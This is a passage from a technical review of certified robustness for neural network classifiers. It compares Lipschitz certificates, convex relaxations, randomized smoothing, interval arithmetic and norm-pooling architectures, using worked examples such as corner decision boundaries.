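For a corner in the plane, the first fold is along the line at 45 degrees to the horizontal axis, and the next folds are along the lines at 22.5 degrees, 11.25 degrees and so on. Each fold moves the upper side onto the lower. This halves the range of angles of inputs from the positive quadrant and leaves their distance from the corner unchanged. After five folds, these inputs are all within 2.8 degrees of the horizontal axis, so the first coordinate is at least 99.88% of the distance. This coordinate equals g(x) with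 N = 16. Five ReLU units therefore replace 17 vectors, and every layer has a computed bound of 1.

A tree built from these folds handles 1,024 facets with 5,115 ReLU units in 50 layers, and its worst case is 1.012ε. The network can be this small because the corners are right angles, so the squared distance splits into separate coordinates. At other corners, the nearest boundary point may depend on many coordinates jointly, and the general piecewise-linear distance described earlier could need a far larger network.

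### What training finds

Leino tested how much extra capacity a corner in the boundary requires by training networks on artificial two-dimensional data with the boundary max(x₁, x₂) = 0. One class lies inside the corner and the other curves around the outside, with every input at least ε from the boundary. Each network had a single hidden MinMax layer with 2, 20 or 200 units, and the training loss included the Lipschitz certificate at ε = 0.5.

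A hand-built network with two units can represent this boundary with the score max(x₁, x₂). The trained network with 20 units had a higher certified accuracy, and only the one with 200 units came close to 100%. Leino concludes that tight certification took 100 times as many units as representing the boundary, but warns that it is hard to extrapolate from such a simple example.

The factor of 100 describes what this training run achieved, and the task itself needs far less. Consider the score

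**max(x₁, x₂, (x₁ + x₂)/√2 + 0.35ε).**

The score has Lipschitz constant 1 and certifies every input that fits Leino's description. In the inner class, both coordinates are at most −ε, so the third term is at most −1.41ε + 0.35ε = −1.06ε. Outer inputs in the positive quadrant are at least ε from the corner, so the third term is at least 0.71ε + 0.35ε = 1.06ε. The first two terms cover the remaining outer inputs. Two folds compute the score, so four MinMax units in two hidden layers are enough, with a product bound of 1.

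This network's boundary cuts across the corner instead of following it. The data allow this because the tip of the inner class is 2.41ε from the nearest outer input, compared with 2ε along the straight edges. Leino's smaller networks also made the corner blunter, and the largest learned a boundary that differed from the original but had the same margin. He suggests that too little capacity may therefore lower ordinary accuracy by making the boundary fit badly, as well as leaving robust inputs without certificates.

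With a single hidden layer, no number of MinMax units is enough to certify all these inputs using the product bound. For the bound to be tight across both straight edges, the score must be a function of x₁ + x₂ plus a function of x₁ − x₂. Such a score rises along the diagonal at a rate of at most 0.71, so it can rise by only 1.71ε between the tip of the inner class and the nearest outer input. Certifying both requires a rise of 2ε. A wide layer can still certify close to 100% of the inputs, because this shortfall affects only those near the corner.

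Experiments by Anil and colleagues better show what happens in many dimensions. They trained networks to reproduce circular cones, the shape a network needs outside a corner. A cone's height at each input depends on the input's distance from a single point. They measured success by estimating the distance between two probability distributions, and the estimate equals 1 for a perfect cone.

| Input dimensions | MinMax, depth 3 | MinMax, depth 7 | FullSort, depth 3 |
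|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The MinMax networks did worse as the dimension increased and better with more depth. FullSort, which sorts all the units in a layer at once, did not have this problem. MinMax can reproduce FullSort by repeatedly swapping neighbours, but this takes many layers. When n values and their weights are sorted in the same order, the weighted sum is the largest over all n! ways of assigning the weights, so one FullSort layer compares the input with a very large number of directions. In a review of this work, *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) notes that two-layer FullSort networks easily fitted some simple functions for which pairwise sorting needed several layers. Anil and colleagues caution that FullSort is often harder to train.

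Training can fit a target very closely in favourable cases. In *Sandwich Slice* (2026), a GroupSort network learned a 1-Lipschitz target with a largest error of 0.025 and an average gradient length of 0.995. The gradient was too short mainly in a thin band where the target's gradient changes direction abruptly.

A more expressive activation made little difference to certified accuracy on images. Prach and Lampert replaced MinMax with their three-piece activation in nine combinations of dataset and layer type. Certified accuracy at radius 36/255 rose in seven of them, but every change was smaller than one percentage point. They infer that MinMax's limited expressiveness may not matter much in practice. The new activation is also piecewise linear, so the comparison doesn't show what curved level sets would achieve.

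### Rounding the level sets only near training data

Certified accuracy is measured only on inputs from the data, so a network doesn't have to round its level sets at every corner of the boundary. Leino warns that training encourages rounding at a corner only if training inputs lie close enough to need it. A test input near another corner may then be robust but uncertified, even if the boundary itself generalises perfectly. Both the boundary and the score function used to certify it would have to generalise.

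Leino notes that certified accuracy generalises worse than ordinary accuracy would suggest. Brau and colleagues report that doubling the CIFAR-10 training data adds about 5% to certified accuracy. Both observations fit Leino's explanation, but more data could also help by improving the boundary. Prach and Lampert observe that 1-Lipschitz networks generally have more difficulty fitting the training data than generalising from it. Much of the shortfall must then already be present on the training images, where Leino's explanation doesn't apply.

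Whether rounding corners near the training data also helps on test inputs depends partly on how the network rounds them. In three dimensions, the score g(x₁, x₂) does not depend on x₃, so it rounds an edge along its whole length, and training inputs near one part of the edge also help test inputs near another. A direct test would measure the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy on both training and test images. If networks round corners only near the training data, the gap should be wider on the test images.

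### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that robustness requires extra parameters for a different reason. If a function with p parameters fits n noisy labels on d-dimensional inputs more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √(nd/p). About n parameters are usually enough to fit n labels, but keeping the Lipschitz constant bounded takes about nd.

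The theorem assumes that the parameters aren't too large and that small changes to them change the function only slightly. Like von Berg and colleagues, it also assumes isoperimetry, which keeps Lipschitz functions of the inputs close to their average. The probability that a single function with Lipschitz constant L fits n random labels is then only about exp(−nd/L²), so a fit is likely only if the class contains about exp(nd/L²) functions. A class with p parameters behaves roughly like exp(p) different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L². *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes two of the original assumptions, including isoperimetry.

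This lower bound is close to the best possible for bounded Lipschitz constants. Bubeck and Sellke construct a function that places a bump of the right sign and height at each training input. Storing the inputs and labels takes n(d + 1) parameters, and on typical high-dimensional data the inputs are far enough apart to keep the Lipschitz constant bounded.

Bubeck and Sellke also estimate that a robust model for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. Robust networks at the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. They call such comparisons highly speculative, partly because nobody knows the effective dimension of the images. The theorem's constants are another reason for caution. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) proves a version with an explicit factor of 1/512. For the CIFAR-10 training set and an isoperimetry constant of 1, this version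 guarantees a Lipschitz constant above 1 only for models with fewer than about 600 parameters. The forecasts therefore rely on how the law scales rather than on its proven constants.

The law applies equally to piecewise-linear and curved functions, so a smooth activation wouldn't avoid the extra capacity it requires. That requirement comes from fitting noisy labels with a function that changes slowly. Leino's corner has no noisy labels, and two units already represent a boundary that is robust at every data point. The network needs extra capacity there only to approximate curved level sets with flat pieces.

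Each bump in Bubeck and Sellke's function depends on the Euclidean distance to a training input, which a piecewise-linear network can only approximate. In 1,024 dimensions, a tree of blocks with 11 vectors each approximates this distance to within about 3%, using roughly a dozen linear pieces per coordinate. For this construction, piecewise linearity therefore multiplies a parameter count of order nd by about ten.

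## The same question for other norms and other certification methods

Leino's incompleteness result applies to Lipschitz certification of piecewise-linear networks under Euclidean distance. Changing only the norm or only the method helps show which combinations cause the incompleteness.

### Measuring changes by the largest component

Many papers use the ℓ∞ norm to limit an attacker's changes, so every pixel of an image may change by up to ε. The inputs within ε of a point then form a cube instead of a ball.

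In the ℓ∞ norm, every certificate for the corner boundary max(x₁, x₂) = 0 is exact. The corner is still a nearest boundary point to (0.6, 0.8), but its distance is now 0.8, the larger coordinate, instead of 1. In the other quadrants, the distance to the boundary is the absolute value of max(x₁, x₂), as before, so this formula now holds at every input. The score also has Lipschitz constant 1 in this norm, because changing both coordinates by at most t changes their maximum by at most t.

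The same holds when d facets meet at right angles. The simple score still certifies no input in a cube beside the corner, but now none of those inputs is robust. For ten facets, the share of the cube that is robust but uncertified falls from 0.9975 to zero.

This works for every piecewise-linear boundary. Such a boundary consists of finitely many flat pieces, each described by linear inequalities. The ℓ∞ distance from x to one piece P is the smallest t for which some point a in P satisfies

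**−t ≤ x_i − a_i ≤ t for every component i.**

Finding t is a linear program, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, and x affects only the constants in the constraints. By linear-programming duality, t is the largest of finitely many affine functions of x. The distance to the whole boundary is the smallest t over all the pieces, so it is also piecewise linear.

Leino's proof of Theorem 2 gives the predicted class a score equal to the distance from the boundary, and every other class a score of zero. The proof works in any norm, because it needs only the triangle inequality and the fact that distances add up along a straight segment. In the ℓ∞ norm, the new score function is piecewise linear, so a ReLU network can compute it. Lipschitz certification with exact constants is therefore complete on piecewise-linear networks in the ℓ∞ norm. The same argument covers the ℓ1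 norm and every other norm whose unit ball has finitely many flat sides. So Corollary 4 depends on combining piecewise-linear functions with a norm whose unit ball is round.

The learner may still have to change the score function. Suppose the boundary is |x₁| + x₂ = 0, a right-angled corner turned by 45 degrees. The score (|x₁| + x₂)/2 has ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant 1, but at (0, 1) it certifies a radius of only 0.5, while the true distance is 1. Adding one linear piece gives max((|x₁| + x₂)/2, x₂), which is exact everywhere. Exact Euclidean certificates for this corner would need infinitely many pieces. In higher dimensions, the number of pieces for the ℓ∞ distance is finite but may be enormous.

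### When the weight limits are the obstacle

This completeness result assumes that the certifier uses the exact Lipschitz constant. In practice, designers usually limit the weights so that the product bound is 1. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, prove that this approach can fail badly in the ℓ∞ norm. They define a standard Lipschitz network as one whose layers have the form

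**x⁽ˡ⁾ = σ⁽ˡ⁾(W⁽ˡ⁾x⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾),**

where the absolute values in each row of W⁽ˡ⁾ add up to at most 1, and σ⁽ˡ⁾ acts on one value at a time with Lipschitz constant at most 1. The activation may be ReLU, the absolute value or a smooth curve.

Their test data consist of inputs whose d components are each 0 or 1, so any two different inputs are exactly 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. Proposition 3.2 states that for any assignment of two labels to these inputs, some Lipschitz classifier certifies a radius of ½ at every data point. The nearest-class rule described earlier achieves this because examples of different classes are 1 apart.

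Theorem 3.5 concerns labels that depend only on how many components equal 1, as in logical AND and OR. For every such labelling rule that uses both labels, there is a dataset on which no standard Lipschitz network can certify a radius above 1/(2d) at every point.

For OR, the dataset needs only d + 1 inputs. The all-zero input belongs to class 0, and the d inputs with a single 1 belong to class 1. Switching component i from 0 to 1 changes a first-layer unit by at most the absolute value of its weight for that component. The absolute values of the unit's weights add up to at most 1, so its changes over all d switches do too. A unit in the next layer combines first-layer units using weights with the same limit, so its changes also add up to at most 1. The same applies to every later layer.

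Over the d switches, the two output scores therefore change by at most 2 in total, so at least one switch changes them by at most 2/d. That switch has to turn a lead for class 0 into a lead for class 1, so the two leads add up to at most 2/d, and the smaller one is at most 1/d. Since both scores can change, the certified radius is half the smaller lead, which is at most 1/(2d).

For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the limit would be about 0.0006, roughly a sixth of one grey level on the usual scale of 256. Zhang and colleagues suggest this helps explain the poor results of standard Lipschitz networks on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. But the theorem is about computing OR, which is a different task from recognising digits, so it does not give a limit for MNIST itself.

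Their Theorem 3.6 applies the argument to approximation. On the unit cube, every standard Lipschitz network differs from the function max(x₁, …, x_d) by at least ½ − 1/(2d) at some input. For large d, this bound is close to ½, the maximum error of the constant function ½. Even in two dimensions the maximum error is at least ¼, so these networks can't closely approximate max(x₁, x₂), the score that gives exact ℓ∞ certificates at the corner.

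The weight constraints cause this limitation, not piecewise linearity, since networks with smooth activations have it too. A ReLU network can compute max(x₁, x₂) as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), but the absolute values of the weights 1 and −1 add up to 2, which exceeds the constraint. Dividing the weights by a large enough number satisfies the constraints and keeps the decision boundary, but it shrinks the margins while the certifier still uses a Lipschitz constant of 1. If the certifier used the true constant, which shrinks too, the certificates would stay exact. The loss therefore comes from the first inequality, between the computed bound and the true constant.

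Gradient-norm-preserving activations don't solve this problem by themselves. The absolute value has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, but Theorem 3.5 still applies to networks that use it. To fix this, Zhang and colleagues propose letting units compute order statistics, such as the largest or second-largest of their inputs. These functions have ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant 1 however many inputs they compare.

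Because MinMax compares only two values at a time, each MinMax layer can at most double the total change in the argument above. A network with four weight layers and three MinMax layers can therefore certify a radius of at most 4/d on the OR data, or about 0.005 for 784 inputs. Computing the maximum of d inputs takes a depth of order log d, and some other functions of zeros and ones need a depth proportional to d.

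An ℓ∞-distance network avoids this dependence on depth. Each unit outputs the ℓ∞ distance from its input to a stored vector w, plus a constant b. If b and every component of w equal −c, for a large enough c, the unit outputs the maximum of its inputs. Two layers of such units can represent every Boolean function, although some functions need exponentially many units.

Zhang and colleagues combine these ideas in SortNet, whose units take weighted sums of sorted values. They choose the weights so that training can estimate each sum without sorting, by dropping inputs at random and taking the maximum of the rest. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, SortNet reached a certified accuracy of 93.40%, compared with 91.79% for a network trained with interval arithmetic. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, it reached 40.39%. A SortNet that uses absolute values as activations is piecewise linear, so these gains didn't require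 curved level sets.

### Relaxations, linear regions and exact verifiers

For Euclidean distance, changing the certification method can also change the result. Methods based on convex relaxation bound the network's output over the whole ball around an input by replacing each ReLU with linear constraints. If a ReLU's input t can range from l < 0 to u > 0, its output is at least 0, at least t, and at most u(t − l)/(u − l). Together, these three constraints give the triangle relaxation, the tightest convex relaxation of a ReLU considered alone.

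Leino discusses two such methods, Fast-Lin and a dual bound by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter. He suggests that both are piecewise-linear limited because computing their bounds resembles evaluating a piecewise-linear network. He does not prove this, and a small example shows that their certified frontiers can curve.

Let f(x) = x₂ − ReLU(x₁), and take an input with x₁ between −ε and ε. Over the ball, the ReLU's input ranges from x₁ − ε to x₁ + ε. The upper constraint therefore has slope α = (x₁ + ε)/(2ε), which depends on the position of the input. The smallest score that the relaxation allows in the ball is x₂ − ε(α + √(1 + α²)), so the certified frontier is

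**x₂ = ε(α + √(1 + α²)).**

This is part of a hyperbola. Both methods use the same upper constraint, so neither is strictly limited to piecewise linearity in the Euclidean norm, and Theorem 1 doesn't apply to them.

A method can produce a curved frontier that is still incorrect. The table gives the smallest x₂ at which each method certifies this network at radius 1, for three values of x₁.

| Method | x₁ = −1 | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 1 |
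|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verifier | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| Convex relaxation | 1.00 | 1.62 | 2.41 |
| Global Lipschitz constant, √2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| Single linear region | 1.00 | never | 2.41 |
| Interval arithmetic | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

The relaxation loses accuracy at x₁ = 0, where the ReLU may be on or off. The Lipschitz certificate is exact there but too small at x₁ = −1, where the score changes more slowly than its worst-case rate. A learner could remove the Lipschitz certificate's error by choosing the score min(x₂, (x₂ − x₁)/√2), which has the same boundary and gives exact Lipschitz certificates for every input in the upper class.

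Changing the network can't always make the triangle relaxation exact. No ReLU network that computes max(x₁, x₂) lets the relaxation give the function's exact range on every box of inputs. The proof by Baader and colleagues starts from the fact that a finite network has finitely many linear regions, so some small square around a point on the diagonal contains no kink except the diagonal. On that square, the relaxation can do no better than it does for the network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). On the unit square, the relaxation bounds this network by (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), although the true maximum is 1.

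A Lipschitz bound gives the exact range on the same square. The score at the centre is 0.5, every input in the square is within 0.5 of the centre in the ℓ∞ norm, and the Lipschitz constant is 1, so the output lies between 0 and 1. The class of piecewise-linear functions can't be responsible for the relaxation's error here, because a simpler method is exact for the same function.

Experiments also show the weakness of single-unit relaxations on networks that are already trained. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the relaxed problem optimally for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR. The optimal solutions closed little of the gap between existing relaxed certificates and attack results. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past this limit by adding inequalities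 for each unit, which substantially increased the number of properties it could verify.

Bounding all the units in a layer jointly is stronger still, but it isn't exact for every network. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* gives an example in which the first layer can output (2, 0) or (0, 2) but not (1, 1). A convex relaxation has to include (1, 1) anyway, because it lies between two possible outputs. If the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, the relaxed minimum is 0, while the true minimum is 1. The paper proves that such errors can be arbitrarily large. Rewriting the network can remove them, as described earlier.

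Methods based on linear regions are the clearest case of a piecewise-linear limit besides Lipschitz certification. Leino considers a certifier by Francesco Croce and colleagues, which accepts an input only if the whole ε-ball lies in one linear region and the linear function on that region has no decision boundary within ε. The certified inputs are therefore those at least ε inside a flat-sided region. Moving flat sides inwards leaves them flat, which proves that the method is piecewise-linear limited. The method also rejects inputs near any kink in the score, however far they are from the decision boundary. For example, if the score is max(x₁, x₂), it rejects (3, 3) at radius 1 because the ball crosses the kink along the diagonal x₁ = x₂.

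Exact verifiers avoid all these losses by considering each combination of ReLU regimes separately. Some give the problem to a general solver for logical formulas or mixed-integer programs. Others use branch and bound, which first tries a fast relaxation and, if that fails, splits the problem into one case with a chosen ReLU on and another with it off. In the example above, the relaxation fails at (0, 1.5) with radius 1, since it needs x₂ to be at least 1.62. After the split, the smallest score is 0.5 when the ReLU is off and 1.5 − √2, or about 0.09, when it is on. Both are positive, so the network is robust there.

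For piecewise-linear networks with Euclidean distance, exact verifiers recover the curved robust frontier that Lipschitz certification misses, but they take more time. With 20 ReLUs that may be on or off, there can be about a million cases to check, and each further ReLU can double the number. Fast relaxations rule out many cases early, but the worst-case running time is still exponential in the number of these ReLUs.

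### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier with a vote. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, and predicts the class that the original classifier returns most often. Let p(x) be the probability of the winning class at x. With two classes, the certified Euclidean radius is

**σΦ⁻¹(p(x)),**

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5 give a radius of 1.16. With more classes, the radius is half of σ times the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the winner's probability and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's.

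*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem about optimal statistical tests, to prove that this radius is the largest that these probabilities alone can guarantee. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary, where the radius equals the true distance to the boundary. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) derives the same guarantee from a Lipschitz constant. If p(x) is now the probability of one fixed class, the function σΦ⁻¹(p(x)) has Lipschitz constant at most 1 and is zero on the smoothed boundary. The guarantee is therefore an ordinary Lipschitz certificate.

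Smoothing therefore keeps the Lipschitz method and changes the score function. Averaging over Gaussian noise makes the score smooth, even if the original classifier is a ReLU network. For the corner max(x₁, x₂) = 0 with σ = 0.5, noise moves the input (0.8, 0.8) into the inner class with probability 0.003. The certified radius there is 1.37 for the smoothed classifier, compared with 0.8 using the score max(x₁, x₂).

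That radius is larger than the distance to the original corner, 1.13, because smoothing also moves the boundary. The new boundary is curved and crosses the diagonal at about (−0.27, −0.27), at a distance of 1.52. The certificate covers about 90% of the distance to the smoothed boundary, but the classifier no longer has the original boundary that Definition 2 requires.

Leino observes that smoothing achieves higher certified accuracy than deterministic methods and suggests that its curved frontiers may be one reason. The comparison can't isolate the effect of curvature, because smoothing also lets the original network have any Lipschitz constant and gives a weaker, statistical guarantee.

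The certifier can only estimate p(x) by sampling, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Zhang and colleagues mention 100,000 noisy copies per image as typical. If the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label and the user accepts a 0.1% chance of error, the certifier can conclude only that p(x) is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. Brau and colleagues point out that the smoothed score has no explicit formula, so even an ordinary prediction requires many evaluations of the network.

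Smoothing loses its advantage in the ℓ∞ norm. Zhang and colleagues cite proofs that it can't give useful ℓ∞ certificates beyond a radius of order 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 colour values, so 1/√d is about 0.018, which is below the common test radius of 8/255, or about 0.031. The proofs leave a constant factor open, so 0.018 indicates how the limit scales, not its exact value. Piecewise-linear networks have no corner problem in this norm.

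### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic tracks each unit's bounds separately, so it ignores any relation between units. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds x − x between −1 and 1, although x − x is always 0.

This can prevent interval arithmetic from certifying very simple classifiers. Take three inputs on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, with the middle one in the positive class and the others in the negative class. The score 1 − |x| is robust at all three for every radius below 1. A ReLU network can compute this score as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). When x lies between −r and r, interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU between 0 and r, so its lower bound on the score is 1 − 2r. This bound proves robustness at 0 only for radii below ½.

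Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that no ReLU network avoids this problem completely. If a network is robust at the three points for every radius below 1, its score must be zero at −1 and 1 by continuity. They show that the score range computed by interval arithmetic then also includes zero on some smaller interval strictly between −1 and 1. That interval lies within some radius below 1 of the middle point, so interval arithmetic cannot prove robustness at that radius.

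An earlier result seems to suggest the opposite. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) prove in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that for every continuous function on a closed and bounded set, and every error δ > 0, some ReLU network gives interval bounds within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box. They cut the function's range into thin horizontal slices, build each slice from small bumps, and clip each slice's output so that the imprecision within a slice can't exceed its height.

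The two theorems are compatible. The first rules out a single network that interval arithmetic can certify at all three points for every radius below 1. The second, applied to 1 − |x| with δ = 0.01, gives a network that it can certify at those points for every radius below 0.99. As with Leino's corner, exact certification is impossible, but a large enough network can come arbitrarily close.

Here, however, the limit comes from the method. The score 1 − |x| is piecewise linear, has Lipschitz constant 1, and equals −1, 1 and −1 at the three points, so its Lipschitz certificates are exact. Piecewise-linear functions already include a suitable score function, but interval arithmetic can't make full use of it.

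Interval arithmetic's treatment of the absolute value supports this conclusion. If a network may use |x| as a single operation, interval arithmetic correctly bounds 1 − |x| between 1 − r and 1. Allowing this operation adds no new functions, since two ReLUs already compute |x|. The bounds change only because interval arithmetic depends on how the network computes the function, whereas a Lipschitz certificate with exact constants depends only on the function. Mirman and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't extend to such activations, but in their early experiments the activations made networks no easier to train or certify.

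With only one hidden layer, interval arithmetic fails even at a small radius if there are enough points. Mirman and colleagues consider points spaced 2 apart on a line, with alternating labels. A robust classifier with one hidden layer always exists, but for any α up to 1, interval arithmetic can't certify any such network at radius α on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, which is nine points for α = 0.5. The network's score has to bend each time the label changes, and interval arithmetic adds up the sizes of the active units' slopes even where the slopes cancel.

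Tighter bounds do not always lead to better training. In their work on the triangle relaxation, Baader and colleagues note that the best methods for training with relaxations all relied on interval arithmetic, even though tighter relaxations were available. They cite evidence that tighter relaxations make training much harder to optimise.

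## Networks with curved level sets

Leino proposes overcoming the limits of piecewise linearity with a new activation that is smooth and, like MinMax, gradient-norm-preserving. No nonlinear layer with as many outputs as inputs can have both properties. But in a footnote he asks only for activations that let a network learn curved functions, and there are several ways to provide those.

### Why a smooth layer can't preserve every gradient

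When an activation h acts on one value at a time, backpropagation multiplies each component of the gradient by the slope of h. So h preserves the length of every gradient only if its slope is always 1 or −1. A continuous slope can't jump from one to the other, so a smooth h must be t or −t plus a constant. *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) proves that without the smoothness requirement, h must still be piecewise linear with slopes of ±1, such as |t|.

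MinMax acts on pairs of values, so it needs a more general argument. Let h be a continuously differentiable layer with as many outputs as inputs, whose Jacobian (the matrix of its partial derivatives) is orthogonal at every input.

- An orthogonal matrix doesn't change lengths, so h can't move two inputs further apart.
- Near each input, h has an inverse, whose Jacobian is also orthogonal. The inverse can't move points further apart either, so h preserves the distances between nearby points exactly.
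- The midpoint of two points is the only point at half their distance from both. So h sends midpoints to midpoints and straight segments to straight segments, which means that h(x) = Qx + b near each input, with Q orthogonal.
- Where two such neighbourhoods overlap, their formulas must agree, so a single formula holds everywhere.

The layer is therefore a rigid motion, meaning a rotation or reflection followed by a shift. If the layer has kinks, the same argument applies within each region between them. Two different rigid motions can agree only on a flat set, so the regions also have flat sides. With finitely many regions, the layer is piecewise linear, as MinMax is, and has no curved parts.

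A layer with more outputs than inputs can be smooth and curved without shrinking small input changes. The sine and cosine units of Kuang and colleagues do this by mapping t to (sin t, cos t). But these units can shrink gradients during backpropagation. At t = 0, for example, they turn the gradient (0, 1) into zero.

Reducing the number of outputs doesn't allow a smooth network to have a gradient of length 1 everywhere either. Let f be a score function with such a gradient, and let u be its gradient at x. If we follow the gradient for a distance t, the score rises by t. Since f has Lipschitz constant 1, the endpoint must be at least t away, so the path is straight and f(x + tu) = f(x) + t. Going backwards gives f(x − tu) = f(x) − t. For any other input y, the Lipschitz condition then gives

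**f(x) + t − ‖x + tu − y‖ ≤ f(y) ≤ f(x) − t + ‖x − tu − y‖.**

As t grows, both sides approach f(x) + u·(y − x), so f is affine and the classifier is linear. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues cite a 1996 theorem by Sakai for this fact and therefore require unit gradients only almost everywhere. A single point where f is not differentiable can be enough to allow a curved decision boundary. For example, the score ‖x‖ − 1 has a gradient of length 1 everywhere except at the origin, and its decision boundary is a sphere.

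### Curves, kinks and slope

By the result just proved, a signed distance function on the whole space has a kink somewhere unless the boundary is flat. For example, the boundary max(x₁, x₂) = 0 has a corner at the origin. Where both coordinates are negative, the nearest boundary point switches from one half-axis to the other at the diagonal x₁ = x₂, so the gradient jumps between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

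Exact certificates for this corner require the score to have a kink, even if they only need to be exact at a single radius ε. The input (−ε, −ε) is at distance ε from the boundary points (0, −ε) and (−ε, 0). If the score has Lipschitz constant K, it must equal −εK at this input for the certificate to be exact, so it must rise at the full rate K towards both boundary points. If the score were differentiable at (−ε, −ε), its gradient would be (K, K), whose length of 1.41K exceeds the Lipschitz constant.

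Lipschitz certification is therefore also incomplete on smooth functions. On any bounded set of inputs, the continuously differentiable score p(x₁) + p(x₂) − p(−x₁)p(−x₂), where p(t) = max(0, t)², has this boundary. Smooth scores fail inside the corner, whereas piecewise-linear scores fail outside it. A smooth function can still approximate the signed distance as closely as we like. One way to construct such a function is to average the signed distance over a small ball around each input.

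Curved level sets also aren't enough without the right slope. Since max(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + |x₁ − x₂|/2, we can smooth it by replacing |t| with √(t² + δ²):

**(x₁ + x₂)/2 + √((x₁ − x₂)² + δ²)/2.**

This score has Lipschitz constant 1, and its level sets are smooth hyperbolas. At (a, a), with a > 0, its value is a + δ/2. The nearest boundary point is (−δ/2, −δ/2), at a distance of √2 times that value. The certificate therefore covers 71% of the distance for any δ, the same share as for max(x₁, x₂). To be exact outside the corner, the score must have curved level sets and also rise at rate 1 across them.

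### Norm pooling

Norm pooling replaces a group of values z with its Euclidean length ‖z‖. By the triangle inequality, its Lipschitz constant is 1. Away from zero, its gradient is z/‖z‖, which has length 1 and points directly away from the origin, as needed outside a corner. Norm pooling can be curved and still preserve gradients because it has a single output and a kink at zero.

Writing x₊ for max(0, x), we can add a second term to obtain the exact signed distance for the corner:

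**s(x) = √(x₁₊² + x₂₊²) + min(0, max(x₁, x₂)).**

| Position of the input | First term | Second term | Signed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates negative | 0 | max(x₁, x₂) | max(x₁, x₂) |
| x₁ positive, x₂ negative | x₁ | 0 | x₁ |
| x₁ negative, x₂ positive | x₂ | 0 | x₂ |
| Both coordinates positive | √(x₁² + x₂²) | 0 | √(x₁² + x₂²) |

Each term has Lipschitz constant 1, so a certifier that bounds them separately gets 2 and halves every radius. But the whole formula has constant 1, so a designer can avoid this loss by treating s as a single unit with a known constant.

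The same formula works when d facets meet at right angles, if the norm and the maximum each include all d coordinates. One such unit is exact for 1,024 facets, whereas the tree of folds described earlier needed thousands of ReLU units and was only nearly exact. This advantage depends on the right angles, because the distance has a different formula at other corners.

Norm pooling also solves the task in Leino's experiment with only two ReLU units. Consider the score

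**√((x₁ + ε)₊² + (x₂ + ε)₊²) − ε.**

The square root is the distance to the region where both coordinates are at most −ε. This region contains the whole inner class, so inner inputs score −ε. The region and the outer inputs lie on opposite sides of the original boundary, each at least ε from it, so outer inputs are at least 2ε from the region and score at least ε. The computed Lipschitz bound is 1, so the certifier accepts every input in the data. Leino's trained MinMax network needed 200 units to come close to this. As in some of the earlier solutions, the new boundary cuts across the corner, this time along a quarter-circle.

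The large image classifier LipNeXt already uses norm pooling (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026, *LipNeXt*). It ends with a norm taken over all positions in the image, so Corollary 4 doesn't apply to it directly. The paper's experiments vary the activation but not the pooling, so they don't show whether the curved level sets help.

### Unitary-gradient networks

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues try to train a network whose margin equals the distance to the decision boundary. In their unitary-gradient network, the difference between any two class scores has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. Each difference therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the certified radius equals the margin.

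The hidden layers use orthogonal weights and a gradient-norm-preserving activation. In the final layer, the difference between the rows for any two classes must have length 1. One way to do this is to divide a matrix with orthonormal rows by √2, since the squared length of each difference is then ½ + ½ = 1. A more flexible version, which adjusts the rows by numerical optimisation, gave similar accuracy.

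Image networks usually start with three colour channels and add many more, but here no layer may have more outputs than inputs. These networks therefore rearrange each 2 × 2 block of pixels into four sets of channels. This halves the image's width and height and quadruples the number of channels, so the total number of values stays the same.

To test the certificates on CIFAR-10, they divided each certified radius by the distance to the nearest adversarial example that a slow search could find. The table gives the averages over correctly classified images on which the search converged.

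| Network | Normalised images | Raw images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet9 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| LargeConvNet | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| LipConvNet5 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Unitary-gradient, with MinMax | 0.96 | 0.71 |

The two columns measure different distances. For raw images, the search had to keep pixel values between 0 and 1, which can put the nearest adversarial example further away. The certificate does not account for this restriction, so it covers a smaller share of the distance.

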